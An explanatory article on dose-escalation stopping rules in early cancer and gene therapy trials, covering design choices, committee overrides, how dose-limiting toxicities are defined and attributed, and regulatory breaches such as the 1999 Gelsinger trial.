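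In its guideline on early trials, the European Medicines Agency expects the protocol to contain stopping rules, justify a maximum exposure, and state what data the team must review, and from how many participants, before each increase in dose. In Britain, MHRA inspectors examine the records of these decisions, and investigators have a legal reason to check the data before they agree to raise the dose.

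Existing requirements already favor caution. A team that wants to exceed the limits in its protocol generally needs an approved amendment first, but under ICH E6(R3), an investigator may depart from the protocol without waiting for one if participants face an immediate hazard.

But regulators do not require a committee to stay at or below the model's recommendation. The protocol update *AGILE* reports that the MHRA approved the AGILE trial. Both the FDA and the MHRA reviewed the niraparib trial, whose committee may also overrule its model. Sponsors who want that limit have to write it into the protocol themselves.

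### The drift toward low doses

Critics argue that letting a committee depart from the rules only to be more cautious will push doses steadily down, until some are too low to work. The protocol blocks the committee's upward mistakes, which would otherwise offset some of its downward ones, so the downward ones accumulate. If five doses each cause DLTs in 10 percent of patients, a team that follows the 3+3 exactly has a 61 percent chance of clearing all five. Reaching the fifth dose takes four escalations. If the committee has a one in ten chance of refusing each escalation the rule permits, and every refusal ends escalation for good, the chance of clearing all five doses falls to 40 percent.

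The problem is worse if the rule's limit is too low. A presentation from the Forum for Collaborative Research describes the option of writing the 3+3 into a protocol and relying on a good committee "to right any wrongs." A committee that can only be more cautious than the rule can correct a limit that is too high, but not one that is too low.

The American Association for Cancer Research's *Session 1B Slides* (2024) describe the example of pralsetinib, a lung and thyroid cancer drug. Two of five patients had DLTs at 300 milligrams. BOIN allowed the team to continue to higher doses, and the effective dose proved to be 400 milligrams. Under the 3+3, according to the slides, the team would have stopped and selected 200. This is a strong argument for choosing the rule carefully, but a weaker one for letting committees exceed it, since the team reached the right dose by using a better rule.

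Supporters of caution-only discretion can reply that a dose below the limit is often not a mistake. *Oncology phase I trial design and conduct* (2022), a set of recommendations from an international task force, warns that a dose chosen for its toxicity may be neither the most effective nor the best tolerated. *Untenable dosing*, by Frankel, Chung and colleagues, argues that target DLT rates generally lack a foundation. If so, a DLT rate below 25 percent does not by itself show that a dose is too low. But the same argument weakens the case for the upper limit, which the team usually derives from such a target.

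Developers can also correct some excess caution later. *Dual-criterion Dose Finding Designs Based on Dose-Limiting Toxicity and Tolerability* (2024) describes the MTD as the top of a safe range, within which a team can randomize patients between the MTD and a lower dose to compare benefit and side effects. This works only if escalation went high enough. A comparison between 100 and 200 milligrams of pralsetinib would not have shown that 400 was better.

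A committee's refusal to escalate need not be final. A committee worried about creatinine can repeat the dose, test the kidneys more often and escalate a month later if the levels settle. This takes three more patients and some extra time. To keep such pauses from becoming permanent by default, a protocol can require the committee to record, each time it declines a permitted escalation, what result in the next cohort would lead it to escalate.

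## Do trial teams follow the rules they write?

Published reports of dose-escalation trials often omit the details needed to check whether the team followed its own rules. Park and colleagues collected 102 trials published in three cancer journals between January 2017 and May 2018. For 57 of them, the paper gave only the total number of patients at each dose, so readers can't tell how many were in each cohort or what the team knew when it escalated. The other 45 papers gave enough detail to compare each cohort with the plan.

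### Cohorts of the wrong size

Only 10 of the 45 teams kept to the planned cohort size throughout. The plan was three patients per cohort in every trial but one, where it was four. Of 331 cohorts, 85 differed from the planned size, by anywhere from three patients fewer to four more. None of the teams explained why the sizes differed or how they handled it.

Changing a cohort's size does not breach a safety rule, and Park and colleagues describe innocent reasons for doing it. A team may add one to three patients at the same dose, usually as a precaution, because nobody can tell whether the drug caused a severe event or because several patients have lasting mild side effects that don't count as DLTs. A cohort can also end up smaller than planned. Suppose three patients start treatment on days 1, 7 and 15 of a trial with a 28-day observation window, and on day 38 the team learns that it cannot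 evaluate the third. A replacement would need another 28 days of follow-up, so investigators often prefer to decide on the two results they have.

Treating one patient too few can raise the chance of escalating past a toxic dose more than treating extra patients does. At a dose that causes DLTs in half of patients, the chance that no one has a DLT is 25 percent with two patients and 12.5 percent with three. By contrast, if a 3+3 team always responded to two DLTs in six patients by treating three more, in breach of the rule, and escalated when none of the three had a DLT, its chance of escalating past the same dose would rise only from 17 to 19 percent. The total of 85 irregular cohorts therefore doesn't measure how much extra risk patients faced, if any.

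Silva and colleagues provide a second, rougher measure. While choosing trials for their re-analysis, they found 34 that had used the 3+3, all published between 2008 and 2014. They excluded six because the team had not followed the design in practice and four because the team had added a dose level after starting. That means 29 percent departed substantially from the design, compared with 78 percent of Park's trials that had at least one irregular cohort, but the two groups were counting different things. Of the 22 trials that Silva and colleagues finally kept, nine had a dose at which the number of patients was neither three nor six, even though fewer than two of those patients had DLTs, and they evidently regarded that as normal. They don't describe the larger departures, so their paper doesn't show whether those teams became more cautious or less.

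### The quercetin trial, cohort by cohort

One older trial gives a more detailed picture. Ferry, Smith and colleagues (1996), in *Phase I clinical trial of the flavonoid quercetin*, tested a plant compound in patients with advanced cancer, at doses from 60 to 1,700 milligrams per square meter. Pallmann, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *Designing and evaluating dose-escalation studies made easy*, later set out its 52 patients cohort by cohort. According to them, the investigators would accept a 20 percent risk of grade 2 kidney toxicity, planned up to 18 cohorts of three, and used a design of the 3+3 type "with several spontaneous modifications." The main departures were these:

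| After cohort | Dose and result | Plain 3+3 | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 945 mg: one DLT in three patients | Treat three more at 945 | Went up to 1,400 |
| 11 | 1,400 mg: DLTs in this cohort and the one before | Treat nobody else at 1,400 | Treated four more at 1,400 |
| 12 | 1,400 mg: no DLTs in four patients | No rule for this case | Went down to 945 |
| 17 | 630 mg: one DLT in two patients | Stay or go down | Went up to 945 |

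The team therefore escalated twice directly after a DLT. The first escalation was more worrying because nobody had yet taken 1,400 milligrams, whereas the second returned to a dose that earlier patients had taken.

These departures from the textbook 3+3 did not necessarily breach the trial's protocol. The abstract of the 1996 paper gives no escalation rule. If the protocol let the investigators decide what to do after a single DLT, they broke no rule by going up to 1,400. Ferry and colleagues also gave the drug on two schedules, every three weeks and every week, while Pallmann and colleagues list all the patients as a single sequence. Some of the moves that look erratic in that list may reflect patients starting on the other schedule.

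Comparing the quercetin team's decisions with BOIN helps show which were defensible. With a 20 percent target, a team using BOIN raises the dose if the observed DLT rate is 15.7 percent or lower and reduces it if the rate is 23.8 percent or higher. After the seventh cohort, one of three patients had had a DLT, a rate of 33 percent. A BOIN team would have reduced the dose, but the quercetin team raised it. After the eleventh cohort, two of the nine people who had taken 1,400 milligrams had had DLTs, and the team stayed at that dose. If all nine count, the rate was 22 percent, and a BOIN team would have stayed too. The 3+3 rules forbid staying at that dose, but the decision was consistent with the risk that the investigators had said they would accept.

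In the next departure, Ferry and colleagues were more cautious than their rule required. They report kidney toxicity in two of the ten patients they could evaluate at 1,400 milligrams, exactly the rate they had been willing to accept, but one of the two cases was grade 4. They went back to 945 milligrams, where three of 14 patients (21 percent) had significant kidney toxicity, and eventually recommended 1,400 milligrams for phase II.

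Later papers report the trial's findings differently. Pallmann and colleagues give the original recommendation as 945 milligrams. Mulholland, Ferry and colleagues, in *Preclinical and clinical study of QC12, a water soluble prodrug of quercetin*, give the MTD as 1,700 for the three-weekly schedule. One of these figures may be a mistake, and a recommended dose need not equal the MTD. Readers can check the MTD from the counts when a team has followed a 3+3 design exactly, but they can't do so here.

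### The right rule with the wrong count

A team can also follow its rule exactly and still escalate when it should have stopped, because the committee has the wrong data. Besides the missing events and laboratory results described earlier, the MHRA inspector's 2018 post on dose escalation describes adverse events that reached the committee with no grade or no judgment about their cause, and committees that did not receive the drug-level data the protocol required them to review. According to the inspector, some of these faults led teams to escalate past their approved stopping criteria, while others only created a serious risk of it. The post does not give the number of trials, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

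The inspector blamed changes in how data reach the sponsor. Staff used to record results on paper, and a monitor checked the forms against the hospital records before anyone entered the results in a database. Electronic forms reach the sponsor sooner, often before that check, and busy sites may not have updated them in time for the meeting. Several laboratories and other contractors may also supply data without knowing that a dose decision depends on their work. One written procedure explicitly allowed committees to use "dirty" data, but the regulator and the ethics committee had not seen the procedure when they approved the trial.

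This kind of failure is hard to notice because the records look correct. If two of six patients have DLTs but one DLT never reaches the listing, the committee sees one in six and escalates, as the 3+3 permits, and the minutes show that the team followed its protocol. These errors also tend to push the dose upward, because a missing DLT looks the same as no DLT. If one in five DLTs went missing, a dose that causes DLTs in 50 percent of patients would appear to cause them in 40 percent, and a 3+3 team's chance of escalating past it would rise from 17 to 31 percent.

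Models are just as vulnerable to missing DLTs. In the worked CRM example, if one of the two DLTs at the third dose is missing from the data, that dose's estimated risk falls from 30 to 20 percent, and the next cohort gets the fourth dose instead of the third. A physician who treated the missing patient might catch the mistake, but in a trial with many sites that physician may not be at the meeting.

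Specialized units have the same problem. The *GCP Inspections Metrics Report* (2023), from the agency's GCP Inspectorate, describes an inspection of an accredited phase I unit, the kind that the 2018 post presented as an example to others. In three first-in-human trials, the dose committee had received drug-level results from failed laboratory runs. The records for only one trial showed that the principal investigator or a delegate knew the runs had failed. The unit had no formal procedure for passing on such a warning. The inspectors confirmed that the dose decisions would not have affected the stopping criteria, but still graded the finding critical because of the potential danger.

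Some breaches are deliberate. The MHRA Inspectorate's *GCP serious breaches the 2018 edition* (2019) describes a trial of an advanced therapy (a gene, cell or tissue treatment). After reports of toxicity, the agency asked for a new assessment of risks and benefits before anyone else received the product. The sponsor and an investigator made a clinical decision to treat another patient without the agency's approval. The sponsor also hadn't told the agency that another country's regulator had put the trial on hold. Once inspectors knew about the breach, they could recognize it easily because the treatment went against a clear instruction.

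### Overrides that nobody has counted

No study appears to have counted how often teams override a model's recommended dose, or how often those overrides raise the dose rather than lower it. The closest is Iasonos and O'Quigley's review of 53 model-guided trials, but overrides are not among the items it lists.

The remaining evidence is anecdotal, and most of it shows investigators being more cautious than their models. The leukemia investigators, for example, chose 3 milligrams when their model recommended 6. Van Werkhoven and colleagues write, without giving figures, that investigators sometimes decline to escalate when the model recommends it, and that this happens more often with the TiTE-CRM than with the ordinary CRM. They attribute the difference to the time element, which is plausible because the TiTE-CRM can recommend a higher dose while many patients are still under observation.

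Even a careful count of overrides could miss the use of judgment in the rViscumin trial. According to Wheeler and colleagues, patient 11 had severe weakness at 4,000 nanograms per kilogram, which the team recorded as a DLT. Patient 26 then had a DLT at 4,800, a grade 3 rise in liver enzymes. The safety committee reclassified patient 11's event as not dose-limiting because it had resolved the same day, and gave the next patient 5,600. With the revised data, the model estimated a 21 percent DLT risk at that dose, against a target of 20 percent. A researcher comparing doses with model estimates would probably record no override, although the committee had changed the model's data just after seeing a new toxicity. The committee still used judgment in going higher, though the choice may well have been sound, since nobody at 5,600 had a DLT.

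Teams can also depart from a plan openly by amending it. *A Phase I Trial of Low-Dose Gemcitabine Combined with ATR Inhibitor Elimusertib* began with a 3+3 design, but the first cohort had significant toxicity. The investigators amended the protocol, replacing the 3+3 with a Bayesian design and cutting the starting dose of both drugs. The planned amount of elimusertib fell from 480 to 160 milligrams per 21-day cycle. An outsider can see what changed and why, which is not true of any of the 85 irregular cohorts in Park's sample.

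A researcher would need the written record described earlier for every dose meeting, including any change to past DLT classifications, to count overrides properly. Until sponsors publish such records, nobody can say whether physicians use their freedom mostly to protect patients or to keep a trial moving.

### How far a written rule predicts conduct

Trials seem to follow their protocols more closely in their general course than in individual decisions. Most of the 3+3 teams in Silva's sample followed the design with few improvised changes, but most of those in Park's sample had at least one cohort of the wrong size. An ethics committee should therefore treat a design's calculated risks as approximate. The 17 percent chance of escalating past a dose that harms half of patients is calculated for teams that base every decision on exactly three or six patients, which few teams do.

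In some trials, the stopping rule is missing or vague at first. The MHRA still often objects to applications because they lack information on safeguards such as stopping criteria for dose escalation, according to its guidance page *Common issues*, updated in January 2026.

Irregular cohorts affect the CRM and BOIN much less than the 3+3. When Park and colleagues simulated teams that changed the cohort size in response to a DLT, the accuracy of both designs barely changed. But the simulated teams always gave the recommended dose, so this result doesn't cover teams that override it.

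Pallmann and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 52 patients in the quercetin trial, including the unusual cohorts and overruled decisions, and still obtained a usable estimate of the MTD, about 1,000 milligrams. After the seventh cohort, their method would have kept the dose at 945, partly because they had added a rule against escalating straight after a DLT. A model can use data from an override, but only after patients have taken the higher dose.

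Flexible designs also make real breaches easier to spot. An inspector who questioned every irregular cohort would have questioned 35 of Park's 45 trials, often over harmless deviations, and might soon stop asking. A BOIN protocol can allow cohorts of two to six patients, so a team that escalates with a DLT rate above the boundary can't dismiss the breach as a technicality.

No design can correct for a DLT that the committee isn't told about, so the protocol needs a separate condition about the data. The MHRA assumes that a committee will review all the data on every patient in the cohort unless the protocol specifies otherwise, and it expects someone to have checked the data. It accepts that a team may justify lighter checks when patients have no other treatments left and time is short. The sponsor has to state this in the protocol so that the regulator can object before the first patient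 is treated.

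## Who decides what counts as a dose-limiting toxicity?

Even a committee with complete and accurate data has to decide which events to count. Suppose six patients have taken a dose and one has had an obvious DLT. Another has a grade 3 rise in liver enzymes but also has cancer in the liver. If the investigator blames the drug, the count is two of six, and under the 3+3 the team must stop escalating. If the investigator blames the cancer, the count stays at one and the next patients get a higher dose. A BOIN team with a 30 percent target would also escalate only if the investigator blamed the cancer.

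The count could also change if the protocol's definition exempts this kind of liver event, or if the team decides that the patient took too little of the drug to be "evaluable" and enrolls a replacement.

### Three definitions compared

*Phase 1 Clinical Trial of Trametes versicolor in Women with Breast Cancer*, which tested a mushroom preparation, used a very strict definition that counted any treatment-related toxicity above grade 1 as dose-limiting.

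Mascarenhas, Ogawa and colleagues (2021), in *Phase 1 trial of olaratumab monotherapy and in combination with chemotherapy*, needed a much longer definition for an antibody given to children with cancer. An event had to be at least possibly related to the treatment and usually grade 3 or above. Grade 3 nausea, vomiting and diarrhea did not count, nor did a grade 3 rise in liver enzymes that lasted fewer than eight days without other signs of liver injury. A severe drop in platelets counted only if the patient bled or the next cycle started more than two weeks late.

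Nicolaides, Nazemi and colleagues (2020), in *Phase I study of vemurafenib in children with recurrent or progressive BRAFV600E*, changed their definition partway through a trial in children with brain tumors. The table applies all of these definitions to four events, assuming that the physicians blame the drug each time:

| Event | Mushroom trial | Vemurafenib, original | Vemurafenib, amended | Olaratumab |
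|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 2 nausea for two days | DLT | No | No | No |
| Grade 3 diarrhea, controlled within five days | DLT | DLT | No | No |
| Grade 3 rash, gone within five days | DLT | DLT | No | DLT |
| Grade 3 drop in platelets, no bleeding or delay | DLT | DLT | DLT | No |

Some of these differences have good medical reasons. Most children in the olaratumab trial also had chemotherapy, which itself lowers platelets. The mushroom team started from a dose already in clinical use and had little reason to accept even moderate harm. But the differences mean a 25 percent DLT rate in one trial may involve much more suffering than the same rate in another. An ethics committee that compares two target toxicity rates also has to compare the DLT definitions.

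Even under the strict definition, people can disagree about what counts as a DLT. The mushroom team reported a severe episode of anxiety at 6 grams a day as "possibly related" to treatment. They also treated women at 9 grams. Whether the episode was a DLT depends on when it happened and on whether "treatment-related" includes "possibly related."

The olaratumab definition ends with a clause that adds any other significant toxicity the primary investigator and the sponsor consider dose-limiting. This is a sensible answer to the complaint that nobody can foresee every harm. The clause can only add events to the count, so it works like caution-only discretion. But as worded, it requires both to agree, so either can keep an event out. It also has no criteria, so an inspector would struggle to show that they should have used it.

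Whoever grades an event also helps decide whether it counts as a DLT. UNC School of Medicine's *Clinicians May Underreport Adverse Events in Phase 1 Trials* reports moderate to poor agreement between patients and clinicians about symptoms. Many definitions start at grade 3, so if a physician records grade 2 for a symptom the patient experienced as grade 3, a DLT can go uncounted without any discussion of the definition.

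### The vemurafenib amendment

Vemurafenib blocks a mutant protein that drives some tumors, and regulators approved it for melanoma in 2011. Nicolaides and colleagues started at the equivalent of the adult dose, 550 milligrams per square meter twice a day, and under their protocol they could lower the dose but not raise it.

Two of the first three children treated at 550 milligrams had a grade 3 rash, which counted as a DLT. The team went down to 420 milligrams, where two of three children also had a grade 3 rash. The next dose under the protocol was 330 milligrams, but the investigators amended the DLT definition instead. Grade 3 rash, diarrhea, infection, fever and sensitivity to light would no longer count if they improved to grade 2 or lower within seven days of treatment. The team then treated seven more children at 420 milligrams and six more at 550. None of these 13 children had a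 DLT under the new definition, and the team recommended 550 milligrams for phase II.

There was a legitimate reason for the change. The rashes had cleared soon after the children paused the drug and did not return when they resumed treatment. Genentech and its parent company Roche, which make vemurafenib, had results from other trials indicating that doctors could manage all five side effects. Nicolaides and colleagues add that their new criteria were closer to those used in other trials of such drugs.

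A lower dose might also have helped the children less. Tumors shrank by more than half or disappeared in five of the nine children who started at 550 milligrams, but in only one of the ten who started at 420. The groups were small, the doses were not assigned at random, and the team found no significant link between drug levels in the blood and response. Still, under the original definition the investigators would have moved further from what may well have been the better dose.

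But the change also deserves some suspicion, because the investigators made it after seeing the results and relied on data from the company that sells the drug. They also exempted other side effects, including infections and fevers, which was more than the rashes required. The new definition also partly explains the lack of later DLTs. The paper lists ten grade 3 rashes of the main type, but only four children had DLTs. The other six rashes may have been repeats in the same child or have come after the first cycle. Any that were new cases in the first cycle would have been DLTs under the original definition.

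The investigators published both definitions, so readers can apply each to the first six children. Four had dose-limiting toxicities under the original definition, but none did under the amended one if every rash improved within a week.

### Did the drug cause it?

Physicians in cancer trials usually choose among five categories of attribution: unrelated, unlikely, possible, probable and definite. In the olaratumab trial and many others, an event can be a DLT only if it is at least "possibly" related, so the choice between "unlikely" and "possible" can determine the next dose. This choice is often hard in advanced cancer. A commentary in Cancer World (2017) criticizes the pooled analysis by Postel-Vinay and colleagues for overlooking this problem, noting that fatigue and abnormal liver tests are common in such patients anyway.

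Mukherjee and colleagues (2011) interviewed 32 oncologists and trial coordinators at six Canadian cancer centers for *A qualitative study evaluating causality attribution for serious adverse events*. The interviewees said they gathered the facts about an event, ruled out other explanations and then considered whether the drug had caused it. They often lacked complete data, and many worried that people make these judgments quickly and subjectively.

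For *Physician-Reported Experience and Understanding of Adverse Event Attribution in Cancer Clinical Trials* (2019), Le-Rademacher, Storrick and colleagues surveyed 165 cancer specialists at the Mayo Clinic and received 61 replies. Only 15 percent of respondents had any formal training in attributing adverse events. Although 80 percent were confident in their own ability, 92 percent had had second thoughts about an attribution. Thirty-five percent said they consulted the patient.

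The problem is worse with a new drug. *Investigator Assessment of Causality*, by Nilsson and Basile, cites FDA guidance telling the agency's reviewers that an investigator's view of causality tends to reflect what people already know about the drug. In a first-in-human trial they know very little, so a physician may well blame the first case of an unexpected toxicity on something else. By the time several more cases make the pattern clear, other patients may be taking a higher dose.

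Late harm adds to the difficulty. *Causality Assessment in Premarketing Drug Clinical Trials* (2016) describes a 1993 trial of a drug for chronic hepatitis B, a disease that can itself cause liver failure. Researchers stopped the trial after one patient suddenly developed liver failure and a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. Several others developed the same illness after they stopped taking the drug, and five patients died.

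### What attribution errors do to the dose

Wrongly attributing a toxicity can push the dose up or down. Suppose a dose causes DLTs in 40 percent of patients, and physicians attribute one in five of those DLTs to something other than the drug. The recorded rate is then 32 percent, and the chance that a 3+3 trial escalates beyond that dose rises from 31 to 45 percent.

Suppose a dose causes DLTs in 10 percent of patients, but each patient also has a 15 percent chance of an unrelated severe event that the physician blames on the drug. The recorded DLT rate is then 23.5 percent, and the chance of escalating falls from 91 to 63 percent. If a trial had five such doses, the chance of clearing them all would fall from 61 to 10 percent.

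Placebo groups show directly how often physicians wrongly blame a drug, since nobody in them took it. *Evaluation of the value of attribution in the interpretation of adverse event* (Hillman, Mandrekar and colleagues, 2010) covers 7,736 adverse events in 398 placebo patients from two large cancer trials. Physicians had called 47 percent of the events in one trial and 50 percent in the other at least possibly related to the drug. When the same patient reported the same event at several visits, the attribution category changed at least once in about a third of cases.

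These physicians didn't know who was taking the placebo, so "possibly related" was often a reasonable answer. In most dose-escalation trials, physicians know that every patient has taken the drug, which probably makes them at least as ready to blame it. Le-Rademacher and colleagues would drop attribution from placebo-controlled trials, because comparing the two groups shows how much toxicity the drug adds. Most early trials have no comparison group, so they have to rely on the physician's judgment.

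The opposite error, dismissing a real drug reaction, is more dangerous for the next patients. Eaton, Iasonos and colleagues (2016), in *Toxicity attribution in phase I trials*, looked for signs of it in 11,909 toxicities from 1,156 patients in 38 trials. Symptoms caused by the cancer should not increase with the drug dose, so if physicians had labeled many drug reactions "unrelated," events with that label would have become more common at higher doses. Events labeled "related" clearly became more common as the dose rose, but "unrelated" events did not.

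This is the best evidence that phase I physicians do not systematically explain away toxicity, but it has limits. For events of grade 3 and above, the p-value for a link between dose and "unrelated" toxicity was 0.09, close enough to the usual threshold of 0.05 that a modest effect could have gone undetected. Physicians also know the dose, and if they blame the drug more readily at higher doses, the number of drug reactions they wrongly call unrelated could stay flat even as real toxicity rises. The result is also an average over 38 trials, which is weak evidence about any one of them.

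Eaton and colleagues also found that "possibly related" events rose with dose, just as "probably" and "definitely" related ones did. A team that ignored "possibly related" events would therefore miss real toxicity, which is a good reason to keep counting them, even though Hillman's results suggest that many have nothing to do with the drug.

In *The impact of non-drug-related toxicities on the estimation of the maximum tolerated dose*, Iasonos, Gounder and colleagues (2012) simulated both kinds of error. Without errors, the CRM was on average 35 percent more accurate than the 3+3. When simulated physicians mistook unrelated events for DLTs 15 percent of the time, the CRM recommended a dose within two levels of the true MTD in 68 percent of trials, against 17 percent for the 3+3. The CRM uses every patient's results, which can outweigh a false DLT, but a 3+3 team that stops after two false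 DLTs does not return to higher doses.

In the same simulations, dismissing real DLTs could make the 3+3 more accurate, but only if it happened about 30 percent of the time. The 3+3 tends to stop at too low a dose, and dismissing DLTs pushes the dose up. It also exposes more patients to toxic doses during the trial. O'Quigley, who co-wrote the paper, is one of the CRM's inventors, but the explanation for the CRM's advantage is plausible regardless of who ran the simulations.

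### Investigators and sponsors

The site investigator and the sponsor both judge whether a drug caused a serious adverse event, and they may disagree. In *Site Investigator vs. Sponsor SAE Causality*, Kopetskie and Chin compared their judgments on more than 1,400 serious events in 76 studies that Kopetskie and Chin's employer, the contract research organization Rho, had supported. Sponsors judged 33 percent of the events to be related to a study treatment or procedure, and site investigators judged 22 percent to be.

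We would expect the opposite if sponsors routinely played down harm. A sponsor sees reports from every site and knows more about how the drug works, so it may recognize a pattern that a single physician cannot. Kopetskie and Chin suggest that stopping rules might use the sponsor's judgment to catch every possible case, although that judgment usually isn't in the trial database in time.

The finding is weak support for letting sponsors decide what counts as a DLT. It comes from one company's clients and covers various diseases and kinds of study, and nobody knows which judgments were correct. Kopetskie and Chin note that some investigators may have changed their answers after talking to the sponsor, and they could not tell how often. Above all, they studied serious events, not DLTs. Calling a serious event drug-related may mean sending the FDA an urgent report, but calling it a DLT can end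 escalation, so a sponsor may be less cautious when judging DLTs.

Staff at PSI, another contract research organization, reported in Applied Clinical Trials' *Interexpert Agreement on Adverse Events’ Evaluation* that sponsors and investigators agreed on 48 of 50 serious events from three later-stage lung-cancer trials. But when four PSI medical monitors judged the same events without seeing the investigators' answers, all four agreed on only 32 percent. Consultation or deference therefore probably explains the high agreement between sponsors and investigators better than independent judgment does.

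Twenty of the 50 events were in patients who had received a placebo with their chemotherapy. The four monitors attributed 1, 4, 5 and 14 of these 20 events to the study drug. With differences this large, a small trial's DLT count could depend on which monitor reviewed it.

The closest peer-reviewed comparison involves independent experts instead of a sponsor. *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial’s safety results* (Godolphin, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018) used data from a stroke trial with 4,011 patients. Local investigators knew who had received the treatment, but the experts who reviewed their reports did not. The investigators called 116 of 1,452 serious events at least possibly related to treatment and the experts called 121 related, but only 45 events appeared in both counts.

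These disagreements did not affect the stroke trial's safety conclusions because the errors largely canceled out across so many patients, but in a cohort of six, one disagreement can change the next dose. The study also suggests that Rho's comparison of totals could hide substantial disagreement about individual events.

### Deciding on attribution in advance

A team can reduce this variation by settling some attributions before the trial. Wages, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *Design of a Phase I Drug Combination Study with Adaptive Allocation*, describe part of a lymphoma trial that varies the doses of two drugs, pralatrexate and decitabine. In the protocol, the team attributes painful mouth inflammation, or a drop in platelets alone, to pralatrexate. It attributes a drop in infection-fighting white cells, with or without a drop in platelets, to decitabine. After such a DLT, the next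 patient cannot receive a higher dose of the drug it was attributed to.

Everyone who applies this rule to the same blood test will reach the same answer, and nobody can adjust it to suit the result. The rule is possible only because physicians already know both drugs' side effects, which they would not for a drug new to humans. It also determines which drug to blame without ruling out the lymphoma or an infection as the real cause.

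For that harder question, *Improving attribution of adverse events in oncology clinical trials* (2019) recommends recording patients' condition more fully at enrollment and sharing reports of side effects faster during the trial. In the opening example, earlier liver tests would show whether the patient's enzymes had been rising before the first dose. The review also recommends replacing the five categories with two or three. This would make records more consistent, but someone would still have to decide which events count as "related."

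### Patients who drop out of the count

A DLT rate also depends on how many patients the team includes, and protocols often allow the team to replace patients who did not complete the observation window. Some replacements are harmless. For example, Wages and colleagues may replace participants who enroll but never receive treatment, since untreated participants can't provide evidence about toxicity.

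A patient who has taken only some of the drug is harder to classify. Nicolaides and colleagues did not consider one child fully evaluable because the child had not taken vemurafenib as directed during the first cycle. Children skip tablets for many reasons, but if a child skips them because they make the child sick, leaving that child out of the analysis removes evidence of harm.

Mascarenhas and colleagues partly dealt with this by counting any patient who finished the cycle or stopped because of an adverse event. But suppose a child stops after ten days of grade 2 nausea. Unless the investigator and the sponsor use their extra clause, the child counts as a patient without a DLT, which makes the dose look safer. If staff instead record the reason as the parents' decision, the child does not count at all.

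Replacing such patients can affect the dose almost as much as misjudging the cause. Suppose again that a dose causes DLTs in 40 percent of patients. If one in five of the patients who would have had a DLT leaves before it appears, and the team replaces them, the DLT rate among the patients counted falls to about 35 percent. The chance of escalating under the 3+3 design then rises from 31 to 40 percent.

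The AGILE team ran its model under each possible classification of a participant who had missed most doses. A committee can do the same when the attribution of a toxicity is disputed. If the next dose differs depending on the answer, the minutes should state that it depended on this one judgment and who made it.

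## Trials in which a stopping rule was put to the test

A dispute over what caused one toxicity matters most when the protocol requires the trial to stop after a single case. A gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania had such a rule, but the investigators continued after several patients had toxicities that met it. Jesse Gelsinger, the last person they treated, died at 18 in September 1999.

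The public knows about Gelsinger's trial and the others below largely because someone was seriously harmed. Inspectors rarely look closely at a team that ignores a rule without hurting anyone, and a team that stops in time has little to report. These cases can therefore help us understand how stopping rules fail or work, but not how often either happens.

### The University of Pennsylvania gene therapy trial

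The trial concerned ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, an inherited disorder in which the body can't dispose of ammonia properly. The investigators gave adults with a partial form of the disease infusions of a modified virus meant to carry a working gene into their cells, and raised the dose from one small cohort to the next. Gelsinger was the 18th participant and the second person in the sixth cohort.

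The rule appears in the FDA's *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceeding and Opportunity to Explain* (2000), a letter to the trial's leader, James Wilson. If two patients had grade 2 toxicities, the trial would go on hold until the investigators, the FDA and the ethics boards of two hospitals had all accepted an explanation. The team also had to halt the study if "a single patient develops Grade III or higher toxicity."

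This rule was much stricter than the 3+3. It specified who had to agree before the trial could resume after grade 2 toxicities, but it set no condition for resuming after a grade 3 toxicity.

All four people in the fourth cohort had grade 3 rises in liver enzymes. An FDA official told a December 1999 hearing on the trial at the US National Institutes of Health that the team had called the agency after the first two of these patients, according to *The Daily Pennsylvanian*, the university's student newspaper. The FDA letter says the agency allowed the team to enroll one more person after each report. Wilson had attributed some of the toxicities to the patients' medical histories, and in January 1999 he told the agency that he would stop enrolling people with certain risk factors, such as long-term use of either of two epilepsy drugs.

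The FDA had therefore already relaxed the rule. It required the team to add a fourth person to the cohort after one grade 3 reaction, much as a 3+3 team treats more people at the same dose after one DLT. This may have been reasonable, but a grade 3 toxicity now led to a phone call and the enrollment of another patient.

The team did not call the FDA after the next two patients had significant reactions. The FDA official told the hearing that the researchers submitted those data two months later and went up to the fifth dose without consulting the agency. The agency had given verbal permission for every earlier increase, and the consent form promised participants that the researchers would discuss each group's results with the FDA before moving to the next.

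### Which toxicities met the rule

The FDA's first letter lists five patients who had unexplained grade 3 toxicities, after which the team failed to stop. Two had raised liver enzymes, one with anemia and the other with low blood phosphate. The other three had fevers, and two of them also had low phosphate.

Wilson replied in March 2001. In its next letter, FDA (2002) cited only the two liver cases as breaches of the stopping rule, because a table in the protocol expressly listed that toxicity as a reason to stop. The narrower charge suggests that it was debatable whether the fevers also breached the rule, but one case was enough to require a halt.

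The team had also revised the section of the protocol that contained the stopping rule, in July and November 1998, after a patient had a grade 3 liver reaction on June 25 with one enzyme at 7.9 times the upper limit of normal. Wilson never sent the revisions to the FDA, so the agency held him to the earlier version. A team can have good reasons to change a rule during a trial, as the vemurafenib investigators did, but those investigators published both versions of their rule.

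The ethics boards could do little to enforce the rule because the team gave them inaccurate reports. In August 1998, less than two months after the June liver reaction, Wilson told the university's board that there had been no significant treatment-related toxicities. A table in the next annual report listed three grade 3 toxicities as grade 2. The FDA also accused Wilson of failing to tell the boards about grade 2 toxicities that occurred as early as the second cohort, so the milder condition for a hold may have been met long before anyone reached the fourth dose.

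### The researchers' defense and Wilson's interests

At the hearing, the researchers apologized for failing to communicate properly with regulators and accepted that they should have told the FDA sooner about the two earlier patients. Wilson denied that human error by his team had caused Gelsinger's death, and said they had never expected what happened to Gelsinger.

University officials added, fairly, that the late data had still reached the FDA months before Gelsinger's treatment. The agency had a report of grade 3 toxicity in all four members of one cohort, and the trial continued for two more dose levels. Gelsinger's father also blamed the FDA for poor oversight.

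The researchers and the FDA also disagreed about whether Gelsinger should have been in the trial. The protocol required blood ammonia below 70 micromoles per liter. The FDA letters describe a male participant, evidently Gelsinger, with a level of 114 three days before the infusion and 91 the day before. The researchers argued that his level had been acceptable when he entered the study months earlier, and that this was what the regulations required. The FDA replied that the measurements closest to treatment were the most relevant, because a patient's condition can change suddenly in this disease.

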